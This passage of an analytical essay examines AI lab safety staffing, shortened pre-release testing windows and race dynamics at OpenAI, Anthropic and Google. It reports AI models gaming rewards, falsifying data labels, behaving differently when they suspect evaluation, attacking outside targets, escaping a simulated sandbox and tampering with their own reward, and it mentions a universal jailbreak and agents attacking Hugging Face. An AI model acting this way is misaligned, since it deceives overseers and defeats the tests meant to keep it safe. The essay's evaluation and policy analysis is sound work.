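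The argument against this is that someone has to judge the model as a whole. A cyber specialist may find a model's hacking skills manageable, and an alignment researcher may think the same of its occasional disobedience, even though the two together could produce something like the attack on Hugging Face.

Who manages the staff also matters a great deal, apart from where they work. An engineer can work with a product team every day while a head of safety sets her pay and defends her findings. OpenAI describes its specialists as reporting to Jain, which fits this arrangement. But Jain reports to an executive responsible for both safety and research, who is therefore the first to handle any conflict between a safety finding and a research schedule. Glaese, who holds that job, came from alignment and may settle such conflicts in favour of safety, but a successor might not.

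Chen told staff in his memo that OpenAI was training models much faster, that release cycles had "come down greatly", and that coordinating safety work was harder than ever. Integration might help testers keep up, but it might equally leave them with the same shortened schedule as everyone else and nobody outside the project to ask for more time.

Chen's claim is unproven. If it is right, safety staff should have been changing more decisions since the reorganisation in July 2026, and they appear to have, since OpenAI has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the Hugging Face incident happened in the same month and would have led almost any company to take similar steps. OpenAI dates its stronger safeguards from the incident. The claim is most plausible for filters and monitoring, which product teams can use immediately, and least plausible for research like Superalignment's, which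 no product team needs this year.

### Anthropic's move of 150 engineers

Anthropic's largest known shift of staff to protective work began in April 2026, though the company did not disclose it until 31 August. Anthropic had just developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable enough that well-resourced attackers might try to steal it. Its staff were also running far more autonomous agents than its older access controls could handle. The security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

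Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. The criteria are probably the most useful detail, because without them a manager under pressure could have declared the work finished whenever a feature fell behind schedule.

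This was six times as many people as Superalignment had at the end, but the comparison makes Anthropic's safety effort look larger than it was. Its engineers were only temporarily reassigned, while Superalignment's staff were full-time specialists in a research problem. The reliability and privacy work would also have benefited Anthropic's customers anyway. Anthropic did not say how many product engineers it had in total, so 150 could be a large or modest share.

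Other staffing figures have similar limits. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that Anthropic was recruiting 32 safety and security specialists in July. A company may have openings because it is expanding or because people have left. Even an exact headcount would not show how much computing power the staff had or whether anyone acted on their findings.

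Anthropic's account of its training environments is better evidence of how a staff shortage affects safety work. An environment is a simulated task on which a model practises during reinforcement learning, and a faulty one can reward the model for cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and problems arose faster than staff could fix them.

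In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the checking process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repair. Each repaired environment needed new certification before another training run, so the checkers could keep individual environments out of training. The process still depended on their judgement, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

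### What raises a team's standing

Executives most readily support safety work that the company already needs for its business. Anthropic's security team protected model weights, the files that contain a trained model, whose theft would be a commercial disaster and a danger to the public. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, was preparing for systems that did not yet exist. Managers could put the team's requests behind ChatGPT's without being hostile to safety. In early 2026, other long-term projects at OpenAI also struggled to compete with ChatGPT for computing credits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*.

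A team also gains influence when other people rely on its measurements in their own work. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Because someone had been watching for this behavior, researchers could go back to a checkpoint from before it began. They would have lost far more than three days of work if they had found the problem after release, so the people training the model had their own reason to want the monitoring.

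Safety teams gain standing fastest after an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed to devote a large amount of computing power to monitoring its agents. It is hard to imagine its executives agreeing to that a year earlier, given how Superalignment's requests had fared. OpenAI also cut its frontier training off from the live internet and now has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

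A safety team that prevents every incident has nothing dramatic to show when it asks for a budget. Anthropic found a partial answer by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that its checks had identified as open to cheating, then putting it through simulated cyber tests. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated company systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better in the same simulations.

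The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit, because it used 80 bad environments, far more than the few a reviewer might miss, and because Anthropic was assessing its own work. Still, it gave the people who check environments evidence of what their work prevents, which they could use in budget discussions before another incident occurs.

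## How a launch date shortens safety testing

A safety team with enough staff and computing power still needs time with the model. The testing window starts when a near-final version is ready for testing and ends at release. Because it comes at the end of the schedule, the testers have less time if training runs late and the company keeps its launch date.

Suppose a company plans to finish training a model on 1 April and launch it on 1 May, which leaves 30 days for testing. If training finishes 25 days late, on 26 April, testers have five days left unless the company moves the launch. The company can't launch without a trained model, but it can launch with fewer tests, and customers won't notice the difference on launch day.

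A launch date can shorten safety testing even when nobody is hostile to safety. Managers only have to treat the date as fixed, perhaps because they have booked an event or expect a rival to launch first. The people who review the results also lose time, as do the engineers who would have to fix any problems. If testers find a flaw on day 20 of 30, engineers have ten days to retrain the model and test it again. If they find it on day 4 of 5, the company has to postpone the launch or ship the model with whatever filter staff can build overnight.

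### What fewer trials can miss

The cost of a shorter window is easiest to calculate for rare failures. Say the model does something harmful once in 10,000 trials on average, and the team can run 1,000 trials a day. If p is the chance of failure in one trial and n is the number of trials, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single trial doesn't produce the failure, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n trials don't. In 30 days the team runs 30,000 trials and has a 95% chance of seeing the failure. In five days it runs 5,000, and the chance falls to about 39%. The company would then probably launch without knowing about the problem. If customers used the model a million times a day, the failure would occur about 100 times a day.

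Under this formula, a team needs about 3/p trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If it sees no failures in n trials, it still can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3/n.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much the number of trials matters. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, gave Astra a simulated research task, and OpenAI published the results in the model's system card. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing any false labels. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Apollo found no false labels in 20,000 runs, which is reassuring but still compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 6,700.

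The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, and that the testers recognise failures. Thirty thousand small variations on ten prompts may provide little more evidence than ten trials. The result also applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in the test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, p is lower in the laboratory than outside it. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because Astra mentioned evaluation so often and the time for testing was so short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

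Some risks do not fit the formula. Whether testers find that a model can help someone build a weapon depends on how skilfully they draw the ability out, and they get better at this as they learn how the model works. Attackers also search for weaknesses deliberately. Transformer reported that the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak (a single method of getting round the safeguards) for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. The expertise mattered far more than the number of attempts. Repeating a test also helps little if the model deliberately underperforms, since it may do so in every trial, or if the harm builds up over weeks of conversation.

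More computing power can shorten some tests but not others. A company with enough chips could run 30,000 automated trials in an afternoon, but chips can't speed up a test that requires an expert to spend a month learning or a real person to hold a three-week conversation.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It had begun recruiting outside experts to probe the model the previous August, according to a system card passage quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. GPT-4's testing is usually said to have taken six months, a figure that City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* takes from the Financial Times. That is fair for the whole effort, but OpenAI did not state how long each expert had access.

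GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post article republished by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter described pressure on safety staff to speed through the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

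A representative of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the tests had taken a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. He had foreseen the problem, and in April he and the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff held dry runs in the weeks before launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

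The fallback was a sensible precaution because it let the company keep its launch date without committing to the newest model. But it could work only if a week of testing was long enough to find something alarming. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but conceded that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future.

The often-cited one week of testing for GPT-4o covered only OpenAI's Preparedness tests for catastrophic risks. Outside experts had worked with successive versions of the model since early March, about two and a half months before launch, according to the system card passage that miclchen quotes. They continued until late June, after the model's public release. OpenAI had held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue safety work on them.

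The claim that OpenAI chose GPT-4o's launch date to get ahead of Google comes from lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges that Altman learned Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May, moved the launch from later in the year to 13 May, and personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. According to the complaint, the earlier deadline "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

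Seven more suits followed that November with similar allegations of a rushed release, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). Another complaint repeated the Google story in 2026. Repetition adds little here. Neither that complaint nor the Raines' cites a source for Altman's motive, and the Post's sources did not mention Google at all. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also applies to GPT-4o a tester's remark about "reckless" testing that the Financial Times published in 2025, about later practice. The dates certainly fit the allegation, but a court has yet to establish it. (Other evidence on how rivals affect launch dates comes later.)

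Even if the allegation is true, the shortened tests had little to do with Adam Raine's death. They covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and a second week of testing would probably not have changed how GPT-4o talked to a suicidal teenager.

The Raines' complaint makes a more relevant point about the kind of test OpenAI used. In August 2025, OpenAI published new scores for GPT-4o alongside its results for GPT-5. The older model had scored 100% on avoiding self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but only 73.5% in longer conversations. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally relied almost entirely on single questions. If so, more trials of the same kind would have kept producing perfect scores. A longer testing period might still have given someone time to notice that the test didn't resemble the way people used the product.

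### The report of April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time. Eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and some outside testers, told the newspaper they had "just days" for work that would once have had several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM quoted a current tester who thought this was a time to be more cautious, not less.

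Someone who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, a detail that Tech Justice Law cites. This is a better argument for long testing periods, because a team with one week would have missed those capabilities. However, GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their methods as they went, and a team testing its successor could use those methods from the first day.

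The size of the cut is hard to measure. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an unsigned wiki, reports that OpenAI's o3 model got less than a week of testing, compared with more than six months for GPT-4, and calls this a reduction of over 95%. But that compares the length of a whole testing programme with some people's accounts of their own part of one. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do without help, had at least 15 days with o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The eight sources are good evidence that many testers had far less time than before, but they don't support a precise percentage for the whole company.

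### How long outside assessors had in 2025 and 2026

Developers rarely publish the length of their own testing windows, so the best figures come from outside assessors. The table uses times that miclchen collected from system cards and assessors' reports, plus Astra's time from its own card. An AI model did much of the collecting and the author checked only some entries, so small errors are possible.

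| Model | Release | Assessor | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
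| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days, 2 of them with high-volume access |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, an evaluation period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of these assessments lasted that long. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest. METR received a first version of the model exactly four weeks before release and spent three weeks evaluating it.

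The times don't fall steadily, since the longest comes in the middle of the period. They also differ because the assessors were doing different jobs. A set of biology questions may take a week, while an open-ended search for deception may take months. Many developers didn't publish the length of their outside tests, so the table could look better or worse than the industry as a whole. Still, no stated time after GPT-5 is longer than two weeks.

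Anthropic has often given outsiders as little time as OpenAI has. It described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received a first checkpoint on 24 January and a second two days later, with the release due on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. Apollo reported no alarming results because it had not reached any results.

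Postponing a launch doesn't necessarily give outside testers more time either. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) noted, but Apollo had only three days to test the model. OpenAI did not explain why, but Apollo was testing a near-final version, which OpenAI may not have had ready much earlier.

Short tests also leave wide margins of error when they do find a problem. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs even when the instructions ruled out internet access. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 70, and someone deciding whether to release the model might view those two rates quite differently.

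### What developers say in reply

OpenAI mainly defends shorter testing windows by saying that automated tests are faster. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, which relies on such tests. This defence is strong for rare failures, since a team that can run ten times as many trials a day needs a tenth as many days. It is much weaker for dangerous capabilities that people discover by working with a model over weeks. Automated tests also measure only what their designers thought to measure, as the single-question tests of GPT-4o appear to show.

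Developers also point out that the final window is only part of the work because they test earlier versions too, as GPT-4o's outside testers did. But later training can change the behaviour being tested. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control its written reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor, increased during reinforcement learning. Testers who relied on an early checkpoint would have found a model that was easier to monitor than the one OpenAI shipped. Earlier tests can shorten the final round, but someone still has to repeat the important ones on the version customers will get.

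A third reply is that some releases are not frontier models and need less scrutiny. OpenAI took this position on GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025 without a system card. If a new model is weaker in every dangerous respect than one the company has already tested, a second full report would mostly repeat the first. But the company itself decides whether a model counts as a frontier model, and without a system card outsiders can't check the comparison behind that decision.

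When a card is missing or late, it is hard to tell whether the company skipped its tests or ran them and was slow to write them up. Customers decide whether to adopt a model in the first weeks after its release, before a late card is available. Even a card published on time may omit how long the testing took. Astra's card gives the length of Apollo's tests but not of AISI's alignment tests, though adding that figure would take only one line.

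## Why a rival's progress can lower a developer's caution

Managers may refuse to postpone a launch because they expect a rival to launch first. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a short mathematical model to show how this pressure can make a developer take more risk, even if it would lose everything in a disaster. The model is theoretical, and the next section covers evidence about actual launch dates.

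### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting safety when µ is small.

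Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ / e

If the lead is at least as large as e, the winner chooses full safety.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.8, B could win by choosing just under 0.5. Winning would then be worth about 0.5 to B, while letting A win would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so B would cut its safety. If A lowered its safety to 0.6, B would have to go below 0.3 to win. Winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to B, and letting A win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B would have no reason to undercut A. A therefore chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster.

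If B then improves to 0.8 while A stays the same, A's lead falls to 0.1, its safety falls to 0.2, and the risk of disaster doubles to 80%. A wins in both cases and would also have won if both teams had chosen full safety, so the competition raises the risk without changing the winner.

The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 1 and averages over all the capabilities that the teams might have.

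| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk, and so does adding teams in most situations. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their capabilities. If two such teams have enmity of 0.5, each values winning over losing at 0.5. A team that gives up 0.01 of safety raises its chance of winning by 0.01, which is worth 0.005 to it. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and making that win 0.01 more dangerous takes away the same 0.005, so it gains nothing by cutting safety. Once teams have information about capabilities, a weak team or a leader with a close rival has a reason to take risks.

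AI developers publish benchmark scores within hours of a launch, so each has a fair idea of how close the others are. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that this knowledge could do harm, but they also pointed out that secrecy hinders trust and makes agreements harder to reach.

### Where commercial AI differs

The model has one winner and one prize. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic both sell to customers, and the company that launches second still earns money. *To regulate or not* (2019) allows for this by modelling a race of many rounds, in which teams sell intermediate products and share the market in proportion to their speed. If outsiders catch a team skipping precautions, that team earns nothing in that round.

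Suppose the market is worth 100 per round, precautions cost 10, and a team without them works twice as fast. Two careful teams split the market and earn 40 each. If one drops its precautions and isn't caught, it takes two-thirds of the market, or about 67. Counting only these sales, dropping precautions against a careful rival becomes less profitable than keeping them once the chance of getting caught rises above 40%. Sharing a market therefore gives a company a reason for caution that the original model leaves out, but only if customers or regulators can find out what it skipped.

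The model's fixed trade-off between safety and speed is also too simple. Monitoring during training can save time, as it probably did with Claude Mythos Preview, while weeks of expert testing on a finished AI system do delay its release. The model therefore fits the last weeks before a release better than the training before them.

In another respect the model may be too optimistic, because in it the winner loses everything if there is a disaster. A company whose AI system helps a stranger commit a crime may lose a lawsuit and some customers, but other people bear most of the harm, so the company has less reason to be careful than team A had.

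### When cooperation is rational

Both teams would do better on average if neither could cut corners. Under the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), with two teams, enmity of 0.5 and public capabilities, each team has an expected payoff of about 0.44 before it knows which of them is ahead. If both had to choose full safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.75. But for an agreement to do so to work, each team has to believe the other will keep it.

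*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely to be rational for a company. The first three are high trust that others will cooperate, much to gain if everyone does ("shared upside"), and much to lose if nobody does ("shared downside"). The other two are that the company would lose little by being careful when others are not ("low exposure") and gain little by exploiting others' care ("low advantage").

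A game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives numbers for these conditions. A team that always plays safe earns 59 points against another safe team and 5.4 against an unsafe one. An unsafe team can earn 121.6 against a safe team and 68 against another unsafe one, but a disaster may wipe out its gains. If the chance of disaster is below 51.5%, two teams limited to these strategies will both play unsafe. Above 92.1%, both will play safe. Between those figures, each team does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so either outcome is stable.

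At a 70% chance of disaster, the unsafe payoffs shrink to about 36 and 20. A team should then play safe if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do so. These percentages depend on the points chosen for the game and shouldn't be applied to real companies, but they illustrate why Askell, Brundage and Hadfield cared so much about trust and correcting mistaken beliefs. They thought developers paid too much attention to relative gains and saw their interests as more opposed than they were. In the middle range, a company that wrongly believes its rival is reckless will become reckless itself, and the rival will then have good reason to do the same.

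### Competitor clauses

Some developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks as a competitor clause, which lets them relax a safeguard or a pause because of what their rivals have done.

Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done so. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". In May 2026, the company described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

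The last condition is well designed. Two companies that both followed it could not lower their safeguards step by step in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a third company with no such rule could lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require a public announcement when it does so.

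Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. The original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind, according to wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The March 2025 version still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

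Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that commitment with two lists, one of what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry list "unilaterally". The gap between the lists is widest for models that could do the work of a large, top-tier research team. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and published findings, but does not guarantee that result.

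An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. If it has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will match or exceed their safety and delay until it can do so. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

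The appendix contains no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the most dangerous situation in the race model. The promise to match careful competitors depends on strong evidence about every one of them, so one secretive company would release Anthropic from it. Anthropic's notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3 list no change to these commitments.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called Anthropic's move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", and argued that the company could have written a condition into the first version if it had always intended one. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that Anthropic was basically abandoning hard commitments, but thought it better to do so openly than to rewrite the rules quietly just before a release. Both are right, because employees and customers who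 relied on the old promise lost something real, but a company that no longer intended to keep it would have misled them by leaving it in place.

Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This reservation was broader than OpenAI's and had no similar conditions on when the company could use it. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework.

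### Staying ahead for safety's sake

Anthropic defends version 3.0 by arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If a careful company with a three-month lead paused for six months, a less careful rival would have the best model by the fourth month and would be winning customers and researchers. The world would have gained at most three months, and the careful company would have less money for safety research and less influence over its competitors. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

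The argument is strong if the rival is both close and careless, but much weaker if the rival would slow down too, or if the company is wrong to think it is the more careful of the two. Any developer can make the same argument. In the race model, distrust has the same effect as enmity, so two companies that each consider the other dangerous will take more risk than two that could accept the other winning.

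A more hopeful argument is that a successful and careful developer can raise its rivals' standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice.

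He was describing his own company, but a rival's document supports part of his account. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's policy. In another, it credited Meta's framework with informing its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Meta was not leading the field at the time, so a company can apparently influence its rivals' rules without having the best model.

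thezvi makes a similar point against Anthropic. A company can race to the top from second place, and by competing for first it encourages everyone else to build more powerful AI faster. If even the best current safety practice is inadequate, as he believes, spreading it is poor compensation for a faster race. The race model gives this some support, since going from two teams to five at an enmity of 0.5 raises the risk from 42% to 67% when capabilities are public, and a well-meaning newcomer counts as a team like any other. But the model treats all teams as equally willing to cut safety, so it can't show what happens when a more careful company takes a careless one's place.

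### Amodei's call for joint limits

In September 2026 Amodei concluded that careful competition was no longer enough. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, his reasons were that AI was becoming better at building AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

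He proposed that developers first give independent evaluators continuing access to check their safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits. Finally, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states where they could, although checking compliance would be difficult. The proposal follows from version 3.0, since a company that won't stop alone has reason to ask others to stop with it. The evaluators would also help provide the evidence about competitors that Anthropic needs to apply its conditional promises.

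Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, as The Indian Express reported in *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Amodei also wanted antitrust waivers, because competition law could block rivals from coordinating their pace of development. Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for a waiver or legislation.

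Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, took the opposite view at a conference in San Francisco that week. "Run as fast as you can," he said, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report. Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI models, so it would lose business in a slowdown, though that doesn't make him wrong. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta's delay shows that a company can wait without others agreeing to do the same, but it is weaker evidence of what a company would do if waiting meant losing first place.

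Governments are probably the larger obstacle. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. In November, Amodei (2026) turned to principles for legislation and voluntary steps Anthropic had taken, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Legislation could bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement, but only in the country that passes it.

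*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) tests Amodei's idea with a model of two firms that can each pause, race or choose any speed in between. Joint restraint can be stable without a binding contract, and it is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster, the danger is greater, and the firms care more about the future. But at intermediate levels of danger, racing is stable too, so the firms could end up doing either. Faster safety research does not rule out racing, even when it advances almost as fast as capabilities can. In the cooperative outcome, two tied firms pause only while their capabilities are not too far above what safety research can handle. Beyond that point they race, so developers who delay an agreement too long may find that neither has a reason to keep it.

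## Evidence that rivals' launches have moved release dates

Armstrong and colleagues' race model explains why a company might cut corners to launch before a rival, but it can't establish that any company has done so. Critics who say that competition made a launch unsafe are usually making three claims: that a rival moved the launch date, that the new date reduced the safety work, and that the reduction hurt somebody. Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for all three. For example, the lawsuits over GPT-4o allege that OpenAI moved the launch to beat Google, but the tests that the new date left less time for had little to do with the harm the families describe.

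### Claude and ChatGPT in 2022

In 2022 Anthropic had an early version of its Claude chatbot and chose not to release it. On the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic worried that a release "would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He called the choice "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

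Amodei was describing a decision more than three years old, and his account makes Anthropic look good. It is still believable, because a young company that holds back its first product gives up customers and publicity. But it is evidence only that Anthropic feared hurrying its rivals, and nobody can say whether releasing Claude early would have done so.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 and a few chatbots in early 2023. Its executives changed their minds, apparently in part because some of them worried that rivals would upstage the company, according to *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times. They gave staff two weeks to release a chatbot built on an older model, GPT-3.5, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

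Other accounts describe a more casual decision. In techyes (2024), a mirror of an article in The Verge, OpenAI staff recall that John Schulman made the final call two weeks before launch. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans, but much of the system already existed and early testers had been using it. Willison (2025) cites a Forbes article according to which OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman says of the staff, "None of us were that enamored by it." These accounts are compatible, since a company can fear being upstaged and still expect little from the product it rushes out.

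There is fair evidence that worry about rivals helped to set ChatGPT's release date. Whether the hurry reduced safety work is much less clear. OpenAI used the older model and held back the more capable GPT-4 until March, so the two-week sprint may have been less reckless than it sounds.

People outside both companies have speculated that OpenAI's staff hurried because they had heard about Claude. If so, Anthropic's restraint gained less time than the company hoped, because a rival can react to an unreleased product.

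### Google's Bard

When ChatGPT appeared, Google had no consumer chatbot, although it had done much of the research behind the technology. It opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. The following month, Bloomberg published an investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) is Insurance Journal's reprint of it.

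In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red" over the competition. Employees said the leaders also decided that the public might forgive a product's flaws if Google called it an "experiment". That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored products for readiness in several categories. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough instead of 99%.

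Employees who tried Bard before its release found serious faults. One reported that Bard's advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and another that its scuba-diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch," in a message to an internal group that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team who had found that Bard was not ready.

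Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with better guardrails and disclaimers. A Google spokesperson said responsible AI remained a top priority.

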